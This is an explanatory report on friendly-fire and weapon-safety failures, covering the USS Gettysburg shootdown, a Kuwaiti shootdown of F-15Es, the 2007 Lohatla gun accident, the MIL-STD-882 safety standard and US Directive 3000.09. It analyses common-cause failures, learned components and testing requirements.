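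Radar coverage was also poor. The Gettysburg had reduced its main radar's coverage so that its helicopter could land, a normal precaution, and restored it only shortly before the first shot. The radar on the E-2D, the carrier's airborne early-warning aircraft, was malfunctioning. Meanwhile, a new watch was taking over in the combat information center, where the crew tracks aircraft and directs weapons. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the new operators did not know IFF was faulty, and WHRO reported that some of those on duty had been there for more than nine hours.

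### Information that should have stopped the firing

Investigators nevertheless concluded that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and that the group's admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The jets were approaching their own carrier at the end of a mission the group had planned, but the Gettysburg had taken no part in the planning. Investigators quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) found that the ship's watch team did not understand when the strike would take place or how the aircraft would return. Some calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

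The most detailed account of what individuals knew is unofficial. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three cruisers of the same type, wrote Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* in early 2025 using unnamed sources, months before the Navy published anything. According to him, at least one operator received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the helicopter landing. He says the radar then lost the jet, and the ship misidentified it as an incoming missile when it reappeared. Eyer asked why the operator who had received the reply did not stop the engagement. If his account is right, the ship had correctly identified the jet but lost that identification when it lost the track.

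Eyer also wrote that another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking up, and the report got stuck in the computer. On the carrier, a woman announced over the air defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough for anyone to act.

By Eyer's account, the ship's missile system automatically challenges a target before any shot and will not fire if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. But if faulty software loses the reply, the system treats a friendly jet like a missile and allows the shot. The group's instructions had the same weakness if, as Eyer believed, the ships were following the usual rule for defending a carrier, which is to shoot anything not positively identified as friendly. As the U.S. Naval Institute (1989) noted, that rule makes the aircraft responsible for proving it is friendly. A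 friendly aircraft is therefore at risk whenever the ship cannot receive that proof.

### Why the checks failed together

IFF, Link 16 and the recognition of radar emissions use different signals, but on the Gettysburg they may have shared a single weak point. Eyer's sources told him that all three kinds of message passed through one program, the command and decision part of the ship's Aegis combat system, and that faults the crew had not been told about sometimes delayed each kind. The Navy has not publicly confirmed all of this, but an officer who briefed reporters said that software connected with IFF had a fault that affected ships across the fleet.

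Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one fault disables several safeguards at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the three aids misses a friendly jet 5 percent of the time, and that when all three miss, the crew fails to catch the error 20 percent of the time. If the aids fail independently, the chance that the aids and the crew all fail to identify a friendly jet is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.000025, or one in 40,000.

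Now suppose that a single software fault blocks all three aids in 1 percent of cases. Each aid still misses 5 percent of friendly jets overall, so testing them one at a time would give the same results as before. But the chance that all three miss the same jet rises to slightly over 1 percent. If the crew fail to catch 20 percent of these errors, both the aids and the crew miss about one friendly jet in 500 (0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002). If the crew do not know about the fault and catch only half of the errors it causes, the figure rises to one in 200.

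| Invented case | Friendly jets that nothing identifies |
|---|---|
| All failures independent | 1 in 40,000 |
| One fault blocks all three aids 1% of the time | about 1 in 500 |
| Same fault, and the crew do not know about it | about 1 in 200 |
| Same again, plus a fourth aid using the same software | about 1 in 200 |
| Same again, but the fourth aid uses separate software | about 1 in 4,000 |

The last two rows assume that the fourth aid also misses 5 percent of friendly jets. It cuts the risk by a factor of twenty if it is installed separately, but barely reduces it if it is routed through the faulty program. Improving the first three aids would also do little, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared fault.

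A shared fault also tends to affect several aircraft in quick succession. If each misidentification were an independent one-in-40,000 event, the chance of three in a row would be one in 64 trillion, yet the Gettysburg's crew targeted three friendly jets within minutes. The software need not be the only common cause, because once the crew believed that missiles were coming from that direction, they would have been more likely to mistake the next jet for a missile.

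The Gettysburg had also sailed with the rest of its group on only seven of the previous 45 days, so its crew missed practice with the carrier's pilots and was left out of the planning. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group. Each problem alone may have looked tolerable to someone who assumed the other safeguards were working.

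### How far the failure was human

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blamed people and organisation. It cited a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (the Navy's term for speaking up, and persisting, when a colleague is about to make a mistake), a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of integrated training between the cruiser and the group. A tanker shortage had cut a planned ten-day exercise for the whole group to two days, and an official complained that there was no time to try something else when a procedure failed.

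The summary did not mention IFF, Link 16 or software. But at the press briefing the same day, a senior officer said the Navy had spent over $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The share spent on the faults that affected the Gettysburg is not public. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives.

Equipment faults probably contributed to the shootdown. The Aviationist reported that no mechanical failures did, but its own account includes malfunctions in the ship's IFF and the E-2D's radar, and the investigators quoted by TWZ listed faulty IFF and Link 16 position reports alongside the crew's lack of proficiency. The investigators still held the captain responsible. They judged his decision to fire wrong given all the information available to him, but accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. According to Breaking Defense's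 *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*, they also faulted crew members for relying too much on the ship's technology, a form of automation bias.

Some evidence suggests that the software alone was not enough to cause the shootdown. More than 30 US warships had taken part in the recent fighting, and the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet, but no other ship is known to have shot down an American jet in the Red Sea. The comparison is weak, though, because probably few of those ships faced a stream of returning jets during an attack while also having radar and Link 16 problems. Near misses may also go unnoticed. In February 2024 a German warship fired at an American Reaper drone by mistake, and the missiles failed to reach it only because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

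But if Eyer is right about the firing interlock, a Mode 5 reply that got through would have prevented the launch no matter how confused the crew were. The shootdown therefore probably needed both the technical faults and the human errors, and fixing only one would leave the other in place. With better training, the woman on the carrier might have repeated her warning until someone listened, but the next tired crew would still have had an IFF display they could not rely on. Even with better software, the Gettysburg's crew would not have known when the jets were due back.

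Eyer suspected that the Navy would blame one captain and leave the wider faults uncorrected. Wikoff's admission and the money spent on Aegis suggest that Eyer was too pessimistic, although the redactions make it hard to judge how much the Navy has corrected.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The Kuwaiti shootdown of three American F-15Es, at around seven in the morning on 2 March 2026, appears to have involved even less automation. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was suspected of shooting them down. If so, the shooter was a pilot in an American-made fighter.

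A former US Air Force fighter pilot told the magazine that a pilot should first interrogate another aircraft by IFF and, if there is no friendly reply, fly close enough to identify it by eye. He said that even an aircraft with its IFF switched off is not a legitimate target unless it shows hostile intent. Because all six aircrew survived, he thought the attacker had probably used heat-seeking missiles with small warheads, fired from behind.

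Nobody had publicly established whether the F-15Es' IFF was on, and the former pilot had very little evidence to reason from. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before, so Kuwaiti forces had reason to be nervous.

The Gettysburg crew members who fired were looking at symbols on a screen and belonged to the same navy as their targets. A Kuwaiti pilot behind an F-15E might have been able to see it, but would have depended on arrangements between two countries for codes, flight plans and radio contact. Both cases involved three friendly aircraft in succession, which again suggests that one mistaken belief carried over from each target to the next. Keeping a person in charge of the trigger does not solve the problem of identifying allies, and a robot with an excellent camera would not solve it either if it lacked the allies' codes and flight plans.

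### What a weapon should do when its identification aids fail

A weapon near friendly forces should detect when its identification aids are degraded, alert its crew, and restrict its own use of force. The Gettysburg's crew appear to have had none of these protections that night. Air Force Times reported that they wrongly believed IFF and Link 16 were working.

A weapon can detect the problem by testing its identification aids against aircraft whose identity is already certain. If nine out of ten such aircraft usually reply to IFF and only five do so now, something is wrong, even if the equipment passes its self-test. The weapon can also compare the number of friendly aircraft reporting over Link 16 with the number that the carrier has launched and not yet recovered. The carrier's count would have cast doubt on the belief that every jet had landed. That count needs to reach the weapon by a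 separate route, or a common fault could disable both the aids and the check.

The crew then need to know how the fault changes the meaning of a contact's failure to reply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five friendly jets are due back for every missile in the air, that 95 percent of friendly jets normally reply, and that missiles never do. With IFF working, a silent contact has an 80 percent chance of being a missile. If a fault hides half of the replies, the chance falls to 28 percent. With IFF completely down, silence gives the crew no information, and the chance is 17 percent, the same as before they queried the contact. A crew who do not know about the fault will still act as if the chance were 80 percent.

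A display that reads "unknown" in all of these cases hides the difference. It should show that IFF is unreliable and since when, and keep the warning up when a new watch takes over. But if the figure of 11 breakdowns a day is roughly right, a crew with an alarm for each one would soon learn to ignore them, so the most prominent warning should be kept for faults that change whether it is safe to fire.

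Restricting the weapon is the hardest part. A ship that stopped defending itself whenever IFF failed would invite attack at those moments, and the Gettysburg's group had faced real cruise missiles that same night. A sensible restriction would tighten in steps. With IFF degraded, the weapon could stop treating a missing reply as evidence of an enemy and require positive evidence, such as a detected launch or a missile's own radar signal. It could turn off automatic fire along the route that returning aircraft use, or require the crew to check with the carrier by voice. The interlock that blocks a shot after a friendly reply could also require a second confirmation whenever the weapon might not be receiving replies.

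Designers must make sure that a learned component does not treat missing information as evidence. A classifier trained mostly on data from working equipment may learn that objects without an IFF reply or a Link 16 report are usually hostile. If it does, every friendly jet will look like an enemy when both systems fail. The classifier needs separate inputs for "no reply", "not asked" and "equipment faulty", and its training and test data must include all three.

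Testers should also switch off the aids in combination. Six aids, each either working or not, give 64 combinations, which is few enough to simulate them all. Testers could then repeat the worst ones with real crews. In some of those trials, they should introduce the fault just before a change of watch and see whether the new crew discovers it before friendly aircraft return.

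## The South African anti-aircraft gun accident of 2007 and the safety standard MIL-STD-882

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun at a South African army training centre went out of control, swung away from its fixed practice targets and fired along a line of other guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. Neither the crew nor a computer had chosen to aim away from the targets, and nobody had mistaken the soldiers for an enemy, so the remedies for the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns (better IFF, shared tracks, a more sceptical crew) would not have helped.

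Engineers treat this kind of danger as a problem of system safety, which means finding the ways a machine could hurt people and reducing the risk of each. The US military's system safety standard is MIL-STD-882. It also covers misidentification, but a gun that turns the wrong way is the easiest example to understand.

### What happened at Lohatla

The gun was a 35 mm Oerlikon GDF-005, or Mark V, with two barrels. The fullest account of what happened is the defence minister's statement to parliament, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). Eight guns stood 20 metres apart, all facing the same way, and the battery was using live ammunition for the first time in the exercise. The targets were on the ground, 1.5 to 2 kilometres away. The crews had set the guns to manual mode, in which they aim at the target and then clamp the barrels. In electric mode, the barrels move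 freely within limits that the crew enter into a computer.

The gun at the right-hand end had a stoppage, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing, which was normal practice. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung completely to the left and one barrel fired a burst that hit the next gun and the crews beyond it.

Accounts differ on how many shots the gun fired and how quickly. Lekota's written statement gives 15 to 20 shots in under a second, while Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that he told parliament the burst lasted one-eighth of a second. Together, these figures would mean at least 7,200 rounds a minute from one barrel, which is far too fast for a gun of this type. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives a more believable figure of eight shells in two seconds. Even two seconds would have left the soldiers beside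 the gun almost no time to take cover.

### The computer that was not to blame

The first reports made the gun sound more like a rogue robot. Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) repeated a newspaper story that a "computerised" gun swung wildly, sprayed hundreds of shells and emptied two 250-round magazines. But Lekota's statement describes one short burst and magazines that hold 137 rounds.

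Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades for the army's air defence artillery in the 1990s, told ITWeb, a South African technology news site, that he couldn't believe the fault was purely mechanical. During firing trials he had seen a gun go out of control several times. The testers had strung a rope between two steel poles to stop it swinging, but the gun eventually knocked the poles down. He suspected both faulty software and missing safeguards. Jim O'Halloran, an air defence specialist at the publisher Jane's, disagreed. According to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007), he said that this was "not a robot gone out of control" and thought a simple mechanical failure more likely.

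The army's board of inquiry also found a mechanical cause. In *Lekota*, Semono (2008) reported from the minister's press briefing that a connection had broken between a selector lever for the gun's hand-motor drive and the gearbox that turns the gun sideways. Engelbrecht reported that the board and the police had ruled out a software fault and human negligence. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, which Army Technology later called a design flaw. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country. The minister said that the manufacturer, which he did not name, had neither reported that failure to South Africa nor explained how to correct it or what maintenance the guns needed. He did not know whether the company accepted responsibility.

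The finding settles the argument about software as far as a second-hand account of an inquiry can, but the press accounts of the briefing do not explain why the clamp failed to hold the barrels or why the gun fired as it turned. A soldiers' union blamed the guns' age and maintenance, according to Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007). Young still thought that someone had been negligent. He told Engelbrecht that the gun had apparently lacked end-stops, which keep a mount from turning outside a set arc and, in his account, also disconnect its electrical and hydraulic systems. His information was second-hand, and he had been wrong about the software, but his question about the safeguards was still a good one because an end-stop works the same way whether a broken pin or a faulty program causes the swing.

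Two days before the accident, another battery had carried out the same exercise with eight guns. Each fired 500 to 800 rounds, for a total of at least 4,000, without an accident. If the ten faulty guns already had sheared pins by then, eight guns picked at random from the 48 would have included at least one of them about 87 percent of the time. Firing thousands of rounds successfully is good evidence that a gun is reliable, but it provides little evidence about a damaged part that matters only when something else goes wrong. An inspector would have learned more about the pins in an hour by removing the cover.

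The army stopped firing all its 35 mm guns while the board worked, according to a parliamentary reply published by People's Assembly. The board recommended that the army inspect the guns, have them redesigned for safer handling, and test them again before accepting them back into service.

### The edition in force

The current edition is MIL-STD-882E, which the Department of Defense first published as *System Safety* (2012). The department issued an amended version, Change 1, on 27 September 2023, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists it as the most current. The U.S. Air Force's local safety rules of 1 May 2026, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still refer to edition E. Change 1 was part of the Pentagon's plan to reduce civilian harm, according to *MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing by two Pentagon officials (DeLuca and Vega, 2024). The levels, matrix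 and software tasks described below follow the 2012 text.

A manufacturer must follow MIL-STD-882 when its contract requires it. A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, and a mishap is an unintended event that causes death, injury, damage or loss. For each hazard, engineers judge how bad the mishap could be and how likely it is, then look up the combination in a matrix.

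The standard defines four categories of severity. A mishap is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million. Marginal covers injuries that lead to at least one lost working day, and negligible covers injuries that lead to none. Both also cover smaller financial losses.

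The matrix below adds the example probabilities from an optional appendix.

| Probability of a mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
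| Improbable: under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The standard also has a level for eliminated hazards, which applies only when the hazard has been removed. Training and warnings are not enough. Because the standard classes a single death as catastrophic, a hazard that could kill somebody is rated at least medium risk for as long as it exists. The matrix puts a burst of fire that could kill one soldier in the same severity column as one that could kill twenty.

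The probability level assigned to a hazard depends on the unit of measurement. The appendix allows probability to be measured per firing, flight hour, mile or lifetime of one item, among other units. Suppose that a robot's turret has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone in each hour of use. Measured per hour, the probability is "remote" and the risk is rated "serious" in the matrix. Over a service life of 500 hours, the chance is about 1 in 200, so the probability is "occasional" and the risk is rated "high". A manufacturer who wants a lower risk rating could therefore pick a smaller unit. The standard requires each programme to document its numerical definitions, so a reviewer can at least see which unit it chose.

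### How much checking the software needs

Engineers can estimate how often a pin shears by breaking many pins. Software has no comparable failure rate, because each program is different and does not wear out. The standard therefore replaces probability with how much control the software has over dangerous hardware. It combines this with the severity of a possible accident to give a criticality index from 1, the most demanding, to 5.

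| Software control category | Role of the software | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, and nothing can reliably step in to prevent a mishap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls the hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms, or shows a warning that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
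| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | Gives the operator safety-related information, but no action is needed to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the developers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. At index 2, they may skip the code analysis, and at index 3, they may also skip the design analysis. At index 4, they need to do only safety-specific testing. At index 5, they don't need to do anything more once safety engineers have agreed that the function cannot affect safety.

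The category names are misleading for readers familiar with the debate about autonomous weapons. In MIL-STD-882, software is autonomous if nothing else can stop it in time to prevent an accident. The motor software of a remotely controlled gun can be autonomous in this sense even if a soldier chooses every target, because the software could swing the barrel faster than anyone could react.

If the developers leave out tasks at index 1, they must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then has to decide whether to pay for the missing work or ask for formal acceptance of that risk. Missing work counts as a serious risk at index 2, medium at index 3 and low at index 4, so developers cannot make the software look safer on paper by skipping tasks.

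### A turret that turns towards friendly troops

A hypothetical ground robot has a machine gun in a powered turret and supports infantry walking beside it. The hazard is that the turret turns out of its assigned sector while the gun can fire.

Several things could cause this. A pin or gear could break, as at Lohatla. A short circuit could drive the motor. The software could confuse left with right, or keep using an old compass heading after the vehicle has turned. An operator could enter the wrong sector, or repeat a command because a slow radio link made it seem to have failed. If a learned component does the tracking, it could follow a friendly soldier who walks in front of the target.

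The severity is catastrophic, because one bullet can kill. Suppose, with invented figures, that the turret of an early prototype leaves its sector on one mission in 50, that friendly troops are in the way half the time, and that the gun fires in half of those cases. The chance of a mishap is 1/50 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1 in 200 per mission. That probability counts as "occasional" under MIL-STD-882, so the initial risk is high.

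The standard ranks remedies by effectiveness, and engineers should move down the list only when the better ones are not feasible or not sufficient. The best remedy is to eliminate the hazard through design. Leaving the gun off the robot would do this, but then the robot could no longer do its job. Mounting the gun so that it always points straight ahead would not eliminate the hazard, because the barrel would still swing whenever the vehicle turned.

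If engineers cannot eliminate the hazard, they can change the design to make a mishap less likely or less severe. They could use a slower motor to give a safeguard, or even a person, time to act. A turret takes 1.5 seconds to turn a quarter-circle at 60 degrees a second, but nine seconds at 10 degrees a second. Engineers could also fit a brake that engages when power fails.

Engineered safety features, such as mechanical stops and firing interlocks, come next. A stop is a solid block that the turret hits at the edge of its arc. An interlock cuts the firing circuit when the barrel leaves that arc. The interlock should measure the direction of the barrel itself, because a sensor on the motor would still indicate a safe angle after the link between motor and turret had broken. Stops suit a towed gun on a firing range better than a moving robot, because they are fixed to the vehicle. If the robot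 turns 90 degrees, its permitted arc turns with it and may now include the infantry. An interlock that uses safe directions relative to the ground needs a compass and software, and the engineers then have to check that software too.

Warning devices rank lower. A siren that sounds when the turret leaves its sector might help with the slow motor, but it would have been nearly useless at Lohatla. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last. For example, a procedure could require the crew to unload the gun before anyone repairs it, then swing the turret through its full arc while the gun is still empty. This would be cheap and probably worth doing, but the standard advises against relying on such measures alone when a mishap could be catastrophic or critical.

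### What is left, and who accepts it

Suppose that the engineers add stops and a firing interlock, and that each fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, and the chance of a mishap per mission drops from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2 million. Under the standard, that probability is "improbable" and the risk is now "medium", the lowest rating possible unless the hazard is eliminated.

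But if one loose bracket holds both the stop and the interlock's sensor, it could disable them together. If that happens on one occasion in 1,000, the chance of a mishap is about 1 in 180,000, and the risk is serious again. Eyer suspected this kind of common-cause failure on the Gettysburg.

Another appendix to the standard rates known software defects by counting the safeguards that remain against a catastrophic or critical mishap. The risk is high if no independent interlock remains, serious if one interlock or human action remains, medium if two remain and low if three remain. This method is useful where nobody has good failure rates. Its weakness is that it counts a human action as equal to an interlock, so even the Patriot crews of 2003 would have qualified as a safeguard. An operator who has only a second and a half to stop a turret should probably not be counted as one.

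An official designated under a separate Pentagon instruction must accept the remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it. For high and serious risks, a representative of the users, equivalent in rank to that official, must formally agree first. In a test, the representative comes from the command responsible for the people and equipment exposed. This rule is sensible because the infantry beside the robot, rather than the programme office, bear the risk.

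Each acceptance of risk applies to a particular configuration and use, so one system may need several over its life. The programme must revise them if accidents or experience with similar equipment reveal a greater danger. It can do this only if somebody reports the problem, which, according to Lekota, the manufacturer of the Lohatla gun had not done.

US weapons also go through a joint safety review if more than one service might use them or operate near them. Hall described the process as it stood in 2017. The organisation that wants an autonomous weapon must first judge whether its risks are unacceptable compared with its benefits. Reviewers then examine how the weapon is stored, handled, transported and used. Initial safety assurance should be complete before full engineering development begins. This review is separate from the policy approval that Directive 3000.09 requires for some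 autonomous weapons.

### Where a learned component breaks the method

The standard defines software as both instructions and data, so a neural network counts as software. A network consists of a short program and a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are mostly right. If the network steers the robot's turret and nothing can intervene, its index is 1, and the developers must analyse its code.

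Under the standard's guidance, developers should map each safety-significant function to the code that carries it out, so that a reviewer can check the particular lines behind a requirement such as "do not track friendly troops". Reviewers can inspect the code of a robot controlled by a neural network, but they will learn little. The code mostly multiplies and adds, and it may contain no errors even if the robot tracks its own infantry. The robot's behaviour depends on the trained weights, and no engineer can identify which part of them keeps the gun off friendly soldiers, so the requirement can be traced only to the network as a whole.

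The effects of a change are also harder to isolate in a neural network. When programmers correct one module of ordinary software, they can often show which functions the correction affects and retest those. Retraining a network on new pictures of enemy vehicles can alter all its weights, including those that made it ignore friendly vehicles. The standard suggests limited or complete retesting, but only complete retesting makes much sense after a network is retrained.

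A programme could honestly record the code analysis as incomplete, accept a high risk and carry on. But every turret with a learned component in full control would then get the same high-risk label, however well or badly its developers had trained and tested it, and officials would soon be signing high-risk forms routinely.

It could also substitute other tasks with formal approval, although under the standard's guidance these should be at least as rigorous as the originals. Developers might trace each safety requirement to the training examples meant to teach it and the tests meant to check it. For the requirement "do not track friendly troops", they would need images of those troops in rain, in the dark, half hidden and beside enemy vehicles, with separate results for each condition. This evidence is useful, but even after good results on a thousand images of soldiers in the rain, developers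 would not know what the network will do with the next one.

A more promising approach is to give the network less control. If it only suggests a direction, and the turret moves and fires only after an operator completes the command and several independent safeguards allow it, the software may fall into the redundant fault tolerant category. Its index for a catastrophic hazard is then 2, and code analysis, which nobody can usefully perform on the network, is no longer compulsory. The developers must still analyze the requirements, architecture and design, and test the software. They must also check the interlock much more strictly, because safety now depends heavily on it, but an interlock can consist of a few switches and a page of ordinary code. Some test aircraft use the same idea, with software monitors that can override a machine-learned pilot.

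### Attempts to fill the gap

The Pentagon knows that the standard has gaps. DeLuca and Vega reported in October 2024 that a technical group had found 62 of them, and that the wider working group included the department's chief AI office. Their briefing does not list the gaps, so it is unclear how many concern learned components. If the department keeps the standard, the Air Force would revise it first as edition F and then as edition G.

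Civil aviation has gone further towards guidance specifically for machine learning. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes draft guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. Their joint committee started in 2019 and published a statement of concerns in 2021. In August 2025 it aimed to publish the guidelines in June 2026, but by that month *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a presentation from the open-source software safety project ELISA, gave the date as the end of 2026. For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization published a specification on safety and AI in 2024. None of these documents is about weapons, and car designers do not usually have to plan for someone deliberately disguising a target with friendly markings.

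*PNW TS 65A-1100 ED1*, a draft international specification circulated by Britain's standards body, BSI, covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe. The robot's firing interlock is a conventional safety function. It can stop a turret controlled by a neural network from pointing at the place where friendly troops are supposed to be, whatever the network proposes. But because it measures angles and does not recognise people, it cannot protect a soldier who has walked into the sector where the gun is allowed to fire, and that soldier's safety still depends on the network or the operator.

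## US Directive 3000.09 and its revision in 2026

MIL-STD-882 covers any dangerous military machine, including a gun that soldiers aim by hand. For weapons that select targets, or help an operator select them, US forces must also follow Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons of the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). The current text took effect in January 2023 and was the first major update since the 2012 original, according to Scharre (2023) in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. Paul Scharre, of the think tank CNAS, led the group that drafted the original. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update.

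The directive is meant to make unintended engagements rarer and less harmful. These include friendly fire, although the directive does not use that term or "fratricide". Its definition of failure includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, so a weapon may have failed even if it did exactly what a confused operator told it to do.

### What the 2023 text requires

The basic requirements apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, whether or not they contain a learned component. Every weapon must go through verification, which checks that engineers built it to its specification, and validation, which checks that it suits its intended use. It also needs realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. A weapon tested only against enemies endangers friendly troops, as happened with Patriot in 2003. Testers must also look for emergent behaviour,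 which nobody designed and which appears only when parts of a system interact in a complex setting. An example is the interference that Postol suspected between Patriot radars.

Under the 2012 directive, a weapon that could not keep to its commander's time limit had to break off or ask the operator. The rule now covers limits on area too. These matter to friendly troops because the fighting can move. Vehicles advancing at 10 kilometres an hour would cover 90 kilometres in the nine hours that a Harpy drone can circle, so an area with no friendly forces at launch could be full of them before the drone comes down.

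If jamming keeps the operator from answering, the weapon must not continue, which is the safer default for anyone nearby. The Department of Defense's 2012 version also explicitly barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from starting to choose its own targets when the link fails. The 2023 version dropped this clause, probably with little effect on deliberate designs, because a drone built to choose its own targets after losing contact would count as autonomous and normally need senior review. But a software error could also make a drone do this, and the old clause at least made engineers think about link failure.

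Designers must protect weapons against tampering, hacking and deception, with more protection where the consequences would be worse. An enemy who took control of an armed robot could use it to attack the infantry beside it. Even without control, an enemy who knew which features the robot's classifier used to identify targets might find a way to make friendly vehicles resemble them.

The directive requires further testing of changes made after the first operational tests, to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features. For a retrained network, that probably means repeating all of the tests. The directive also requires monitoring for changes in the surroundings that make new tests necessary, such as the arrival of an ally whose vehicles were not in the original data. But it also calls for AI that engineers can quickly reprogram with new data. If retraining takes a day and proper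 retesting takes a month, a commander under attack will want to skip the retesting. The 2023 text leaves some room for this, since it requires "appropriate" testing of changes, a qualifier that was not in the 2012 text.

Controls must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform by itself. For example, in 2003 the tactical director who ordered Patriot launchers to ready did not expect one to fire. Operators also need clear feedback on the system's status, which the Gettysburg's crew lacked when they wrongly believed that IFF and Link 16 were working. The services must certify that operators have been trained in what the weapon can do, and must teach them its limits under realistic conditions. The technology should also be explainable to the people who use it.

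### Senior review

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before it is made available for operational use.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
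| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations have shown that equipment, training and doctrine allow it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
| People and things that are not targets | The design and planned use account for the risk to them | Monitoring is in place for changes that could cause failures |
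| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

A modified weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially", so it is unclear how much a learned classifier can be retrained before the weapon needs new approvals.

Four groups of weapons are exempt. The first is semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. The second is operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, ships or vehicles against very fast or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people. The third is supervised weapons that defend deployed unmanned vehicles, on the same condition. The fourth is autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming. All four groups must still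 meet the requirements on testing, controls and training.

These exemptions make sense if the main worry is machines that seek out and attack people, but they are poorly suited to preventing friendly fire. Patriot, when defending bases against missiles in automatic mode under a crew's supervision, would probably have been exempt, as would Phalanx. The best-documented cases of automated weapons harming their own side therefore involve weapons that can skip the directive's most demanding check. In 2023 the department widened the exemption to include networked weapons located away from the base they defend, whose supervisors may know less about which friendly forces are near the weapon.

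In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive senior review. Under a waiver, the programme must still do its own testing, but senior officials do not check that the testing was good enough. The 2012 waiver could not cover the legal review. The new waiver clause has no such exception, although another paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews.

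It is unclear whether any weapon has gone through senior review. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that none had yet been required to. The outlet inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for more transparency and reported that an official declined to discuss individual weapons at a January 2023 briefing. The prospect of a review may have discouraged developers from proposing dangerous weapons, but outsiders have no record of a decision from which to judge how reviewers would weigh a risk to friendly troops.

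### Why there is no required failure rate

The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic objected, in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate. The policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", as CSIS noted of the earlier text. In 2026 a Pentagon official quoted by NDTV said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which goes further than the directive. The official was answering a question about a targeting doctrine, according to which future warfare may be fast enough to require "completely autonomous systems".

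Some flexibility is reasonable, because a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile while a drone operator may have an hour to choose a target. But the "appropriate" standard would protect friendly troops better if it required programmes to measure how many of the machine's mistakes operators catch, which Patriot's developers never did.

The directive sets no numerical failure rate either. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence", and unintended engagements must fall to "acceptable levels". The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive itself contains none. The same official is to provide concrete, testable requirements for all "non-AI elements" of these weapons. For the AI, the official is to provide testable requirements that put the department's ethical principles, which include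 reliability, into practice. The directive therefore leads more directly to a measurable requirement for the motor that turns a gun than for the classifier that decides where to point it.

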